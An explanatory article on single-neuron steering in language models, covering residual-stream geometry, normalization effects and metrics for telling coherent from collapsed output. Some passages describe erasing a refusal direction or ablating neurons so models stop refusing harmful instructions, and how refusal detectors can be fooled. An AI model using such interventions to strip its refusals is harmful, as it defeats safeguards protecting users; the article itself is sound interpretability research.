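# When intervening on a single neuron controls a language model's behaviour, and when it collapses the output

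## What a neuron adds to a model's state, and what counts as controlling a behaviour

Single-neuron steering is a technique for studying large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A researcher picks one of the several hundred thousand small units, called neurons, in the network, raises or lowers its activity while the model writes, and looks at how the text changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers need direct access to those computations, so most of the work uses models whose developers have published the weights.

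Results vary widely from neuron to neuron. Qwen3-4B, a small open chat model, normally answers the question "What is a computer?" in English. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) pushed one neuron in that model and got an ordinary definition of a computer written entirely in Chinese. The switch worked on all twelve English prompts tested. Liu also pushed a neuron close to the model's last layers, one that Liu had forecast to be controllable. Pushing it changed no behaviour at any strength that left the text readable, and stronger pushes made the output degenerate. A push can also have very little effect. When Liu gave matched pushes to ten random neurons from the first neuron's layer, the model kept answering in fluent English.

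### The vector that every layer reads and adds to

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as a stored representation of the token and then passes through a series of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-4B. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately.

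Neither block replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes an update of the same length, and adds the update on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a plain sum:

stream after layer L = starting vector + all attention outputs up to L + all feed-forward outputs up to L

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. It picks the next token from these scores, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

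The addition matters for steering because the sum contains no record of which block supplied which part. If an experimenter adds a vector at layer 20, every block from layer 21 onwards reads it along with everything else, as does the final matrix. The effect of changing a neuron's activation therefore depends on how the rest of the network processes the altered sum, which is why the same operation can produce good Chinese in one case and garbled text in another.

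### One neuron's share of the sum

A neuron, in this literature, is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all. Most recent open models build their neurons to a gated design called SwiGLU, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the clearest account of how one works. Each neuron has three weight vectors. Two of them read from the stream and the third writes to it:

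activation = Swish(gate weights · x) × (input weights · x)

contribution to the stream = activation × v

Here x is the residual stream after a rescaling step described below, and the dot is the inner product, which measures how strongly x points along a given set of weights. Swish is a smooth function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The vector v, the neuron's write direction, is one column of the block's last weight matrix, the down-projection. It is the same for every input, so only the activation, a single number, changes from token to token. The block's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons.

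Suppose, for illustration, that the gate reading is 2 and the input reading is 3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3 and the neuron adds 5.3 copies of v to the stream. If the input reading is −3, the activation is −5.3 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. A gate reading of −2 nearly shuts the gate. Swish(−2) is about −0.24, so for either input reading the activation shrinks to about 0.7 in size and its sign reverses. The two readings therefore have four combinations of sign, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting such neurons, reports that a neuron can have quite different functions in each. "Turning a neuron up" is therefore ambiguous in steering, because the model itself adds v in some contexts and subtracts it in others, so an experimenter has to try both directions.

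The rescaling step, called normalization, divides the stream's vector by a measure of its size (in the common version, the root of the mean of its squared entries) before a block reads it. Doubling the stream's length without changing its direction therefore leaves the next block's input unchanged. Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input one can treat this division as multiplication by a constant, and researchers who only want to read a model's state usually do. This no longer works once someone adds a large vector, because the addition makes the stream longer and the division then shrinks everything else in it. The model may still hold all its information about the question, but that information is now smaller relative to the added vector.

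### Ways of intervening

Experimenters change a neuron's contribution in four main ways. Writing a for the activation the neuron would have had anyway, they differ in what they add to the stream:

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | Net change to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | sets the activation to zero | −a × v |
| Pinning | fixes the activation at a chosen value c | (c − a) × v |
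| Amplification | multiplies the activation by k | (k − 1) × a × v |
| Injection | leaves the neuron alone and adds t copies of v to the stream | t × v |

All four interventions move the stream along the line through v, so Liu treats pinning and injection as one operation. The four still differ in practice, because an injection of fixed size adds the same vector at every token, whereas amplification does nothing at tokens where the neuron is inactive. Whether pinning and injection are equivalent also depends on the architecture. Google's Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 models apply a second normalization to the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the stream, which limits what pinning can do but does not affect injection.

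Some researchers ablate a neuron by setting its activation to its average over a body of text rather than to zero, because zero may be an unusual value for a neuron that is normally somewhat active.

### Removing a behaviour and producing one

The behaviours discussed here come from two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text and, in doing so, picks up languages, arithmetic and much else. Alignment training then turns it into an assistant. Developers reward answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or train directly on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization). The model learns to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests, which the literature calls refusal. Language routing is the choice of which language to answer in. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), an earlier paper with the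 same first author as *Leverage Is Not Reach*, places refusal and language routing in different classes. In its account, alignment training installs refusal against a tendency from pre-training, while language routing comes from pre-training itself and runs largely through attention.

Saying that a neuron "controls" either of these can mean two things, which need different experiments. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, which researchers test by ablation. When Liu and colleagues set twenty neurons to zero in the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the rate at which it gave way to users who objected to its correct answers fell from 36.7% to 0% on 30 questions. The model also became worse at correcting errors within a single exchange, so the twenty neurons seem to have a broader function than making the model give way. Doubling the activations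 of ten of them raised factual correction from 52% to 88% on 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if activating it produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency strictly, as the behaviour occurring when only that component is active. No single neuron could meet this definition for writing Chinese, because the grammar and vocabulary are elsewhere in the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, uses a looser sense that fits steering experiments better, including claims about single neurons. In this sense, adding a direction suggests sufficiency "in a context", with the rest of the model running as usual.

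Neither result implies the other. Models often have redundant pathways, so a neuron that the model uses may turn out to be dispensable when someone ablates it. Conversely, an edit can change behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit reliably changed a model's answer, but through a pathway that was dormant until the experimenters intervened. The edit therefore revealed nothing about how the model normally arrives at the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives refusal as an example of what such tests can establish. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses, one may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the test, but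 not that one has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

The same applies to the language neuron. Pushing it is enough to make Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese, but that doesn't show whether the model relies on it when a Chinese speaker asks a question.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

Papers in this area often justify working with single neurons by saying that neurons are sparse. The word covers two findings.

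Few neurons matter for a given behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, such as the preference for "are" over "is" after "The parents". When they kept about 200 neurons running normally and fixed all the others at their average activations, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. When they fixed only those 200, the preference almost disappeared. They count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Liu and colleagues likewise traced the wording of refusals to about 50 neurons, or 0.014% of the total.

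Any given neuron is also rarely active enough to matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through a larger Qwen model. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect in the top and bottom 3% of their range, and most had a single dominant function.

The first finding makes it plausible that a small intervention could change a behaviour, though 200 neurons, or even 50, is still far more than one. The second is more of a warning, because holding a normally inactive neuron at a high value for every token of an answer puts the model in a state it would seldom reach by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about ablation and steering generally, and recommends testing many prompts and comparing the results with controls. Later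 layers often don't process these unusual states well.

### Coherent control, and the open question

A changed output is therefore weak evidence of control. Coherent control means that the behaviour flips while the text stays fluent and on task. If the prompt asks what a computer is, an explanation in Chinese meets this standard. A fluent Chinese paragraph about the weather fails because it is off task, and a long string of repeated Chinese characters fails even though a program that only detects Chinese script would count it as a success. The standard applies to the rollout, which is the whole text the model generates while the push is on, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input and an answer can start well and then become incoherent. A neuron counts as a gate only if pushing it reliably switches the same behaviour across prompts.

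Researchers knew that vectors in the residual stream could control behaviour in this way before anyone tried it systematically with single neurons. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each model's residual stream that governed refusal. Erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Intervening on the direction can thus both remove and produce refusal, the two effects distinguished above, although Barez and colleagues caution that a model may also represent refusal in other ways.

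But researchers compute such a direction for the purpose, by comparing the model's internal states on two sets of prompts. A neuron's write direction is just one column of a matrix learned in training. There are hundreds of thousands of these columns, and the 2024 result does not show which will steer a behaviour, which will wreck the text and which will do neither.

Liu writes that "no theory predicts when intervening on a single neuron coherently controls a behavior" and when it collapses the output instead. Liu distinguishes a neuron's leverage, its power to move the model's internal state, from its reach, the coherent change in behaviour that follows. Liu proposes comparing the strength of push at which the behaviour flips with the strength at which the text collapses. On this account, the neuron controls the behaviour if the flip comes first. Liu concedes that this rule is close to a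 definition of coherent control. It becomes an empirical claim only if both thresholds can be worked out before intervening on the neuron. So far, Liu derives only the collapse threshold, using the model's weights and a calibration run on ordinary text.

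## How pushing one neuron turns the model's internal state

Liu compares two thresholds, both of which are values of the write alignment, the cosine of the angle between the residual stream and the neuron's write direction v. The write alignment is 0 when the two vectors are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. A push adds a vector along v to the stream, which turns the stream towards v and raises the write alignment. The longer the added vector is relative to the stream, the further the stream turns.

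### From dose to angle

Let R be the length of the stream at the layer of the push, and V the length of v. A dose t adds a vector of length tV. If the stream and v start at right angles, the old stream and the added vector form the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. The new stream is the longest side, with length √(R² + t²V²). The cosine of the angle between the new stream and v is the side along v divided by the longest side:

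write alignment = tV / √(R² + t²V²)

Dividing top and bottom by R leaves a formula that depends only on the ratio tV/R. Liu defines the coherence budget B as the dose at which this ratio equals 1, so B = R/V and the ratio is t/B. This is the relative dose, g:

write alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

The stream has then turned away from its old direction by the angle whose tangent is g.

Take a stream of length 120 and a write direction of length 0.8. The budget is 120/0.8 = 150, and three doses give these results:

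| Dose t | Relative dose g | Write alignment | Angle turned | New length of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 18° | 126 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 170 |
| 225 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 56° | 216 |

Write alignment rises almost in proportion to the dose when the dose is small, then levels off. It reaches 0.9 at a dose of about 310 and 0.99 at about 1,050, but no finite dose brings it to 1. Negative doses follow the same curve in the direction opposite to v.

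A dose is hard to interpret without dividing it by the budget, because streams differ so much in length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that the stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a steering strength tuned at one layer is unreliable at another. In Liu's models, the length varies roughly tenfold across layers. If the stream in the example were 12 long instead of 120, the budget would be 15, and the dose of 150 would give a write alignment of 0.995. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the same ratio for steering vectors that switch Qwen3.5-2B and Granite-4.1-8B from English to Chinese. Many of the settings that worked changed the stream by a modest fraction of its length, and larger changes more often came with unstable or degenerate text.

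Even within one layer, a single budget is an approximation, because Liu measures R once, on generic text, while the stream's length varies from token to token. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation three quarters of the way through seven models. Across generated tokens, the standard deviation was 11 to 16% of the mean in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, and 21% in Gemma-2-9B. At the dose of 150, a token whose stream is 12.5% longer than average would reach a write alignment of 0.66, and one whose stream is 12.5% shorter would reach 0.75. That difference is tolerable, but the first token of a prompt is a more extreme case. Its stream in Llama and Qwen models can be far longer than the others, so a push that turns the rest by 45° may hardly turn it.

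### When the stream already leans towards the neuron

Before the push, a neuron with activation a has already added a times v to the stream, so the write alignment starts at roughly a/B even when the rest of the stream is at right angles to v. With an activation of 5.3 and a budget of 150, the starting alignment is about 0.035. It matters only when the activation is large compared with the budget. Liu reports two such neurons, with starting alignments of 0.36 and 0.24.

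For a starting alignment c₀, the old stream already has a component c₀R along v. The push adds tV to that component, and the triangle no longer has a right angle. The law of cosines then gives

write alignment = (c₀ + g) / √(1 + 2c₀g + g²)

which becomes the earlier formula when c₀ is zero. The two directions are now unequal. From a start of 0.36, a relative dose of 0.33 raises the write alignment to about 0.60, while the same dose with the opposite sign only brings it down to about 0.03. Reaching −0.60 takes a relative dose of about −1.05, three times as large. An experimenter who tries equal doses in both directions on such a neuron is therefore comparing a large turn with a small one.

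Aparin and Gaintseva solve the problem in reverse, for steering with concept vectors. They choose a target alignment γ and compute the dose that each token needs. In units of the budget, their result is

g = γ√(1 − c₀²) / √(1 − γ²) − c₀

This is Liu's formula solved for g. Using it token by token removes the scatter that a fixed dose leaves.

### What the measurements add to the trigonometry

Liu calls the curve "universal" and reports that measured write alignments matched it to two decimal places across six architectures. Most of that agreement was guaranteed, because any vector added at right angles to another follows the curve, so a neuron with no influence on behaviour fits it as well as a gate does. The measurement tests only whether write directions start nearly at right angles to the stream. On average they did, with write alignment close to zero before the push, and the six models'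 results lay within 0.02 of one another at every dose.

This is roughly what chance would produce. Llama-3.1-8B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosines between random vectors would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 (1/√4,096). Trained weights are not random, so this was still worth checking. But each of Liu's points averages eight neurons, which can hide a few whose starting cosine is well away from zero, as it was for the neurons at 0.36 and 0.24. For an individual neuron, it is safer to measure c₀ and use the longer formula.

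The curve also describes the stream only at the point where the push is added. Later blocks transform the turned vector further, and what the model writes depends on how they transform it.

### Does normalization discard the added length?

The push also makes the stream longer, by a factor of √(1 + g²). Liu sets this aside on the ground that every later computation reads the stream through a normalization, which removes the extra length, "so only the rotation survives." For the next block's input this is right. (The normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so the angle that a block reads can differ somewhat from the angle in the stream.)

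The stream itself keeps the extra length, however. *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (2026) states that length drops out of what a block reads, but not out of the full residual state. The extra length therefore affects how far a block's output turns the stream. Suppose the next block adds a vector of length 12 at right angles to the stream. This would turn the example's unpushed stream, which has length 120, by almost 6°. After the dose of 150, the stream is 170 long, and the same output turns it by only 4°. After the dose of 225, it turns it by about 3°. The same applies to every later block, so a long stream is harder for the rest of the network to redirect.

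Similarly, a large added vector can shrink the difference between two token scores at the final readout. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) writes this difference as a sum of contributions, one from each component of the network, divided by a scale that all of them share. A large vector that favours neither token adds nothing to the sum but increases the divisor. If nothing else changed, the dose of 150 would shrink every such difference by 29%.

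Experiments that change angle and length separately have given mixed results. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved the streams of Pythia-410M, a small research model, by equal distances, either by turning them in random directions or by stretching or shrinking them. Turning raised the model's prediction error 42.9 times as much as changing length did at the smallest distance, but only 1.4 times as much at the largest. Changes of length did more harm to subject-verb agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4 points at a middling distance, against 1.6 for turning. In TinyLlama, the prediction-error result was also reversed, and small changes of length did about five times as much damage as turning. This matters here because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, as do the Llama and Qwen models that Liu studied, while Pythia uses an older kind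 of normalization.

One model with 1.1 billion parameters is weak evidence, and Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found the opposite in newer and larger models. Across eighteen models from six families, rotating a component of the stream disrupted the output far more than shrinking it did. The two tests are not quite comparable, since shrinking one component also changes the direction of the whole stream.

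Aparin and Gaintseva come closest to the question that matters for steering, which is what length does once the angle is fixed. They turned the stream to a chosen alignment with a concept such as positive sentiment, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. Length hardly affected how strongly the concept came through. It did affect perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

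| Alignment with the concept | Perplexity, original length kept | Perplexity, stream 20% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

The figures are multiples of the unsteered model's perplexity. Extra length made no real difference when the push was gentle, but it helped when the push was strong. At 0.7 it helped in all 70 comparisons, though the model was still badly damaged, with perplexity 83 times the unsteered level.

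Extra length weakens later blocks, so its benefit is a little surprising. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the concept. The triangle suggests a similar explanation. Adding a vector leaves the original content at full size, but turning the stream at constant length shrinks that content to make room for the concept, and later blocks still add outputs of their usual size. However, the benefit did not appear in another of Aparin and Gaintseva's comparisons. When they gave every token the same additive push and then restored each stream's original length, the results were close to those of the push alone.

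So the claim that only the rotation survives is too strong, at least for fluency. This matters little for Liu's own measurements, because when an experimenter injects a multiple of v, the angle determines the length, and one number records how far the push has gone. But the thresholds may not carry over to methods that rotate the stream without lengthening it. A plain push that takes a stream from right angles with v to an alignment of 0.7 also makes it 40% longer, more than any factor Aparin and Gaintseva tried.

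### Why pinning fails in Gemma-3

Pinning and injection are interchangeable in most open models because these models are pre-norm, meaning that they normalize what a block reads but add its output unchanged:

new stream = x + Block(Norm(x))

The second normalization in Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 sits between the block and the stream, a design that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, named after the Greek for "around":

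new stream = x + Norm(Block(Norm(x)))

The second normalization is meant to keep training stable. Kim and colleagues found that as pre-norm models trained, the variance of the residual stream came to grow exponentially with depth, and that the second normalization kept this growth close to linear. It does this by limiting how much any block can add. A normalized output always lies on a fixed ellipsoid, however large the input (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*).

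For a single neuron, this means that raising the pinned value soon does little to increase the write alignment. Suppose the stream is 120 long, the second normalization always returns a vector of length 24, and the learned gains are all equal. Suppose also that the block's other neurons together produce a vector of length 20, at right angles to v. If v is again 0.8 long, pinning the neuron at 25 gives it a vector of length 20 as well. After normalization, the neuron and the others contribute about 17 each, and the write alignment is 0.14. Pinning the neuron ten times higher raises its contribution only to 23.9 and the write alignment to 0.20, which is nearly the limit. The other neurons' contribution falls from 17 to 2.4, so in this design a hard pin mostly replaces the block's output instead of adding to it.

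Liu compared pinning with injection. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-2B, which are both pre-norm, the two methods gave similar results, and pinning raised the write alignment to 0.9 or higher. In Gemma-3-4B, pinning any of the four neurons Liu tested made the alignment level off at 0.19 or below, whatever the pinned value, and the text stayed coherent. Injection, which adds v after the second normalization, still raised the alignment to about 0.9 in Gemma, but the output collapsed long before the alignment got that high.

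A write alignment of 0.19 corresponds to a turn of about 11°, and to a block output about a fifth as long as the stream. A rough calculation suggests this size is reasonable. If every block added a vector of equal length at right angles to the rest, the stream's length would grow with the square root of the number of blocks. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers of two blocks each. Halfway through, after 34 blocks, the next block would add a vector 1/√34, or about 0.17, times as long as the stream. The real limit need not fall steadily with depth as this estimate implies, because *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that the gains of the second normalization in Gemma-2-9B grow with depth, almost without exception.

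*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) also provides direct evidence that the second normalization determines what reaches the stream. It checked whether the outputs of Gemma-2's blocks add up to the change in the stream. With the raw outputs the typical error was 94%, but with the normalized outputs the error was below one part in ten million. Removing the normalization to see whether the cap disappears would not be a fair test, because trained models depend on it. When *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) switched off the normalizations after the blocks in trained Gemma-3 models, the stream collapsed.

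Liu measured the cap in only one Gemma-3 model. The formula implies a similar cap in Gemma-2 and in OLMo 2, another open family that normalizes block outputs, but the cap's height would depend on each model's gains and the length of its stream. In any such model, a failed pin shows only that the neuron could not turn the stream far enough by itself. Testing whether the neuron's write direction could steer the behaviour requires an injection.

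## How to tell coherent output from collapsed output

Liu defines the trigger as the write alignment at which a behaviour flips, and the collapse ceiling as the write alignment at which the text becomes incoherent. The range between them is the control window, which is closed if no push flips the behaviour while keeping the text coherent. A poor test for coherence can put either threshold in the wrong place.

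### Repetition, scramble and drift

Strong pushes can collapse text in three ways. Some make the model repeat a word or phrase until it reaches the length limit. According to Liu, this is typical of neurons in late layers, whose write directions point towards a particular token at the final readout. Neurons in early layers more often produce scramble, a string of unrelated tokens, because the pushed residual stream ends up in a state that matches no token well. The third kind of collapse is harder to spot because the text stays grammatical but no longer addresses the task. At large doses, the Qwen models Liu tested sometimes wrote boilerplate or filled in templates unrelated to the prompt.

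Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, can help detect collapse but is unreliable on its own. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, it is about 10 bits. Repetition sits near the low end and scrambled text near the high end, with fluent text in between, so any single cut-off misses one kind of collapse. Two cut-offs would work better, but the entropy of fluent text also varies widely. The next token is almost certain after "the United States of" and hard to predict at the start of a paragraph. Entropy also doesn't help identify off-task text, since a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject is about as predictable as one on the right subject.

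### Counting distinct word pairs

Liu uses the distinct-bigram ratio instead. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring words, and the ratio is

number of different word pairs / total number of word pairs

Liu treats text as collapsed when the ratio falls below 0.30. A few short examples show how this works (ignoring capitals and punctuation):

| Text | Pairs | Different pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
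| "A computer is a machine that stores and processes data" | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| "the computer", three times in a row | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| "the computer", four times in a row | 7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| The first sentence, three times in a row | 29 | 10 | 0.34 |
| "lantern of seven quickly beneath invoice purple however" | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |

The floor is lenient, because an answer that gives the same sentence three times passes and fails only at the fourth repetition. Liu's ceilings therefore mark the point where repetition is already heavy. A stricter floor would lower them, though perhaps only slightly, because Liu finds that coherence drops abruptly once it starts to decline.

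The last row is more worrying because pure scramble gets a perfect score. Liu argues that repetition and scramble both lower the ratio under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because the text has little variety in either case. That may be true of Liu's experiments, which all used greedy decoding. But in several of the studies below, the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a long scrambled output could have hardly any repeated word pairs.

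The ratio also fails on Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats a whole passage as one word. Liu notes that the ratio is then 1.0 whatever the passage contains, and instead divides the number of distinct characters by the total. The sentence 电脑是处理数据的机器 ("a computer is a machine that processes data") has ten characters, all different, and scores 1.0. The word 电脑 ("computer") four times in a row scores 2/8, or 0.25. Like the ratio, this measure misses scramble, because random characters can also score close to 1.

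Long texts cause the opposite error. Common pairs such as "of the" recur while the total keeps growing, so the ratio tends to fall with length. Liu reports false readings of collapse on fluent answers longer than about 128 tokens. Ordinary prose repeats few pairs in 128 tokens, which is only about 100 English words, so lists and stock phrases probably contribute. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Their measures of repetition also drift upwards as a conversation gets longer, so they report the same measures for unsteered conversations for comparison.

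Word and character counts cannot detect when text has gone off task. If an intervention makes the model drift off topic before it starts repeating itself, the ratio sets the ceiling too high, and part of the apparent control window contains fluent but useless answers.

### Scoring errors that look like control

When Liu pushed the language neuron in Qwen3-4B close to the ceiling, the model still produced Chinese, but the text had broken down into repetition. A program that only checks for Chinese characters therefore can't detect the upper edge of the window. Liu adds that one reported success with language injection at a fixed strength was degenerate repetition, which a coherence check would have revealed.

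Liu and colleagues' stated standard is better. They injected a computed direction, rather than a neuron's write direction, and switched Qwen3-4B's answers to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. Their definition of a switch requires more than ten Chinese characters and fluent, factually correct Chinese. The character count alone would let collapsed output pass, because the word 计算机 (another word for "computer") repeated four times has twelve characters.

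Refusal detectors are even easier to fool, because many of them count a success whenever a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" is missing. Scramble contains no such phrase, so it counts as compliance. Typography can produce the same error, since a program that looks for "can't" with a straight apostrophe misses the same word with a curly one. The damage can be large. When Liu and colleagues ablated a large set of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, every prompt that the model had previously refused counted as a flip, but roughly half of the answers were degraded. (Studies of refusal also need stricter grades of outcome, because a coherent answer that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing useful.)

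Scoring errors can also hide real control. In one of Liu's arithmetic experiments, a neuron at first seemed to have no effect. Even before the push, the scoring program could extract an answer for only one of the twelve prompts, because the output limit was too short for the model to finish. Longer rollouts corrected the result. Liu now checks how many outputs the program can extract an answer from. If the text is coherent but the program can't find an answer in it, the experiment has failed and can't show whether the neuron has an effect.

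Combining coherence and the target behaviour in one score creates a different ambiguity, because a low score can mean either that the steering was too weak or that it made the text incoherent. Readers need the coherence figures to know which. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts a reply only if it is coherent and shows the target behaviour. At the lowest steering strength, all 313 replies were coherent, but only one counted. At a strength of 3, only 63 were coherent, and at 5 only four.

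### Matching the sign of the push

Often only a positive push or only a negative push on the neuron flips the behaviour, but a strong enough push of the other sign may still collapse the output. Suppose a researcher tries both signs and takes the weakest push of either sign that causes collapse as the upper limit for control. If that push has the sign that never flips the behaviour, the limit is irrelevant to control. It may be lower than the strength needed to flip the behaviour with the other sign, in which case the researcher would wrongly conclude that the neuron can't control the behaviour without collapsing the output.

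This happened with one of the fifteen neurons in Liu's prospective test, which compared forecasts with later measurements. The first measurements put the trigger at 0.67 and the ceiling at 0.57, so by Liu's rule the neuron should not have been controllable, but it was. The collapse at 0.57 had occurred on the sign that never flipped the behaviour. A finer measurement on the controlling sign put the trigger at about 0.40, and the text stayed coherent at every dose tested on that sign, so the ceiling was at least 0.85.

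Liu checked all fifteen neurons in the same way, since correcting only the result that contradicted the theory would be suspicious. For ten of them, the output collapsed without a flip on the inactive sign, but this made no material difference to the published figures for the nine other than the one that contradicted the theory.

Independent work supports treating amplification and suppression separately. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as a humorous or a sycophantic one. For all six personas in both models, coherence broke down earlier and more steeply when they amplified the persona than when they suppressed it. They steered with computed vectors, so the size of the difference may not carry over to neurons.

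### What benchmarks miss

Many steering studies use standard tests of ability to check for damage, but Izawa and colleagues found that these tests mostly failed to detect incoherent text. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except one that makes things up, even at steering strengths where open-ended answers had become incoherent. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which is too short to become repetitive or scrambled. Izawa and colleagues also steered only the response tokens, so a one-letter answer may hardly have been steered. IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, did detect damage, but coherence had already collapsed at weaker strengths.

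Perplexity was no better than entropy as a warning of collapse. Izawa and colleagues measured how badly the unsteered model predicted the steered text, and found no clear relation to coherence. One likely reason, as with entropy, is that a model soon learns to predict a loop, so repetitive text can score better than good prose. Herbster and colleagues use the logarithm of perplexity, but combine it with other measures, including how close each steered answer is in meaning to a normal one.

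### Judging by another language model

The alternative is to have a second language model read the answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built the broadest of the recent evaluation suites, applying 15 measures to 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. A judge model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it expresses the target concept, whether it is relevant to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The judge is instructed to ignore other kinds of damage when giving each score, so the relevance score, for example, depends only on the topic and not on grammar or coherence.

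Suppose a researcher pushes a language neuron and asks "What is a computer?" These are the verdicts one would expect on five possible outputs:

| Output | Count of Chinese characters | Word-pair ratio, split at spaces | Share of different characters | Fluency judge | Relevance judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct definition in Chinese | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The Chinese word for "computer", forty times | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
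| Unrelated Chinese characters, few of them repeated | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| A fluent Chinese paragraph about the weather | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| A fluent Chinese explanation that a computer is a kind of fish | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Yang and colleagues combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. This rejects the repetition, the scramble and the weather report, but not the false answer about the fish, because none of the three scores measures truth. The suite tests knowledge and truthfulness separately, but it takes the answers from the probabilities the model assigns to the options, before the model has written anything. A model could therefore choose the right option and still write nonsense when asked to explain it.

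Coherence scores from Izawa and colleagues and from Herbster and colleagues are not comparable, because the two studies gave their judges different criteria. Izawa and colleagues told their judge to look for clarity, confusion and made-up content, so it should give a lower score to fluent text that contains made-up content. Herbster and colleagues asked theirs only about fluency, structure and grammar.

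A judge can miss repetition if the text it reads is too short. Yang and colleagues stop the judged answers at 128 tokens, so their judge can't detect a loop that starts later. Some repetition appears only over a whole conversation. Herbster and colleagues compared adding the same vector at every token with two methods that steer only the tokens that need it. In single answers to their honesty test, all three methods scored about 87 to 89 out of 100 for coherence. In longer conversations, adding the vector at every token produced much more repetition than the other two methods, both within and between answers. To measure this, they had to count sentences and four-word sequences that had already appeared in earlier turns.

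Judges also disagree with people, about as much as people disagree with one another. Yang and colleagues rely on an earlier check in which five people rated 30 steered texts. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge's ratings and the people's, and 0.57 among the people's ratings. This level of agreement is good enough to compare averages over hundreds of answers, but it is weak support for a verdict on one neuron from a dozen prompts.

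Other suites cover less of the problem. According to Yang and colleagues, AxBench checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following, SteeringSafety focuses on safety, and CLaS-Bench focuses on steering between languages. FaithSteer-BENCH tests each method at a single strength, so it cannot locate a trigger or a ceiling. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) first finds how strongly each behaviour can be steered before the text degrades, then fits a straight line to show how every other behaviour changes with steering strength. Finding the limit first keeps collapse from being counted as a side effect, but a straight line hides sudden changes in behaviour.

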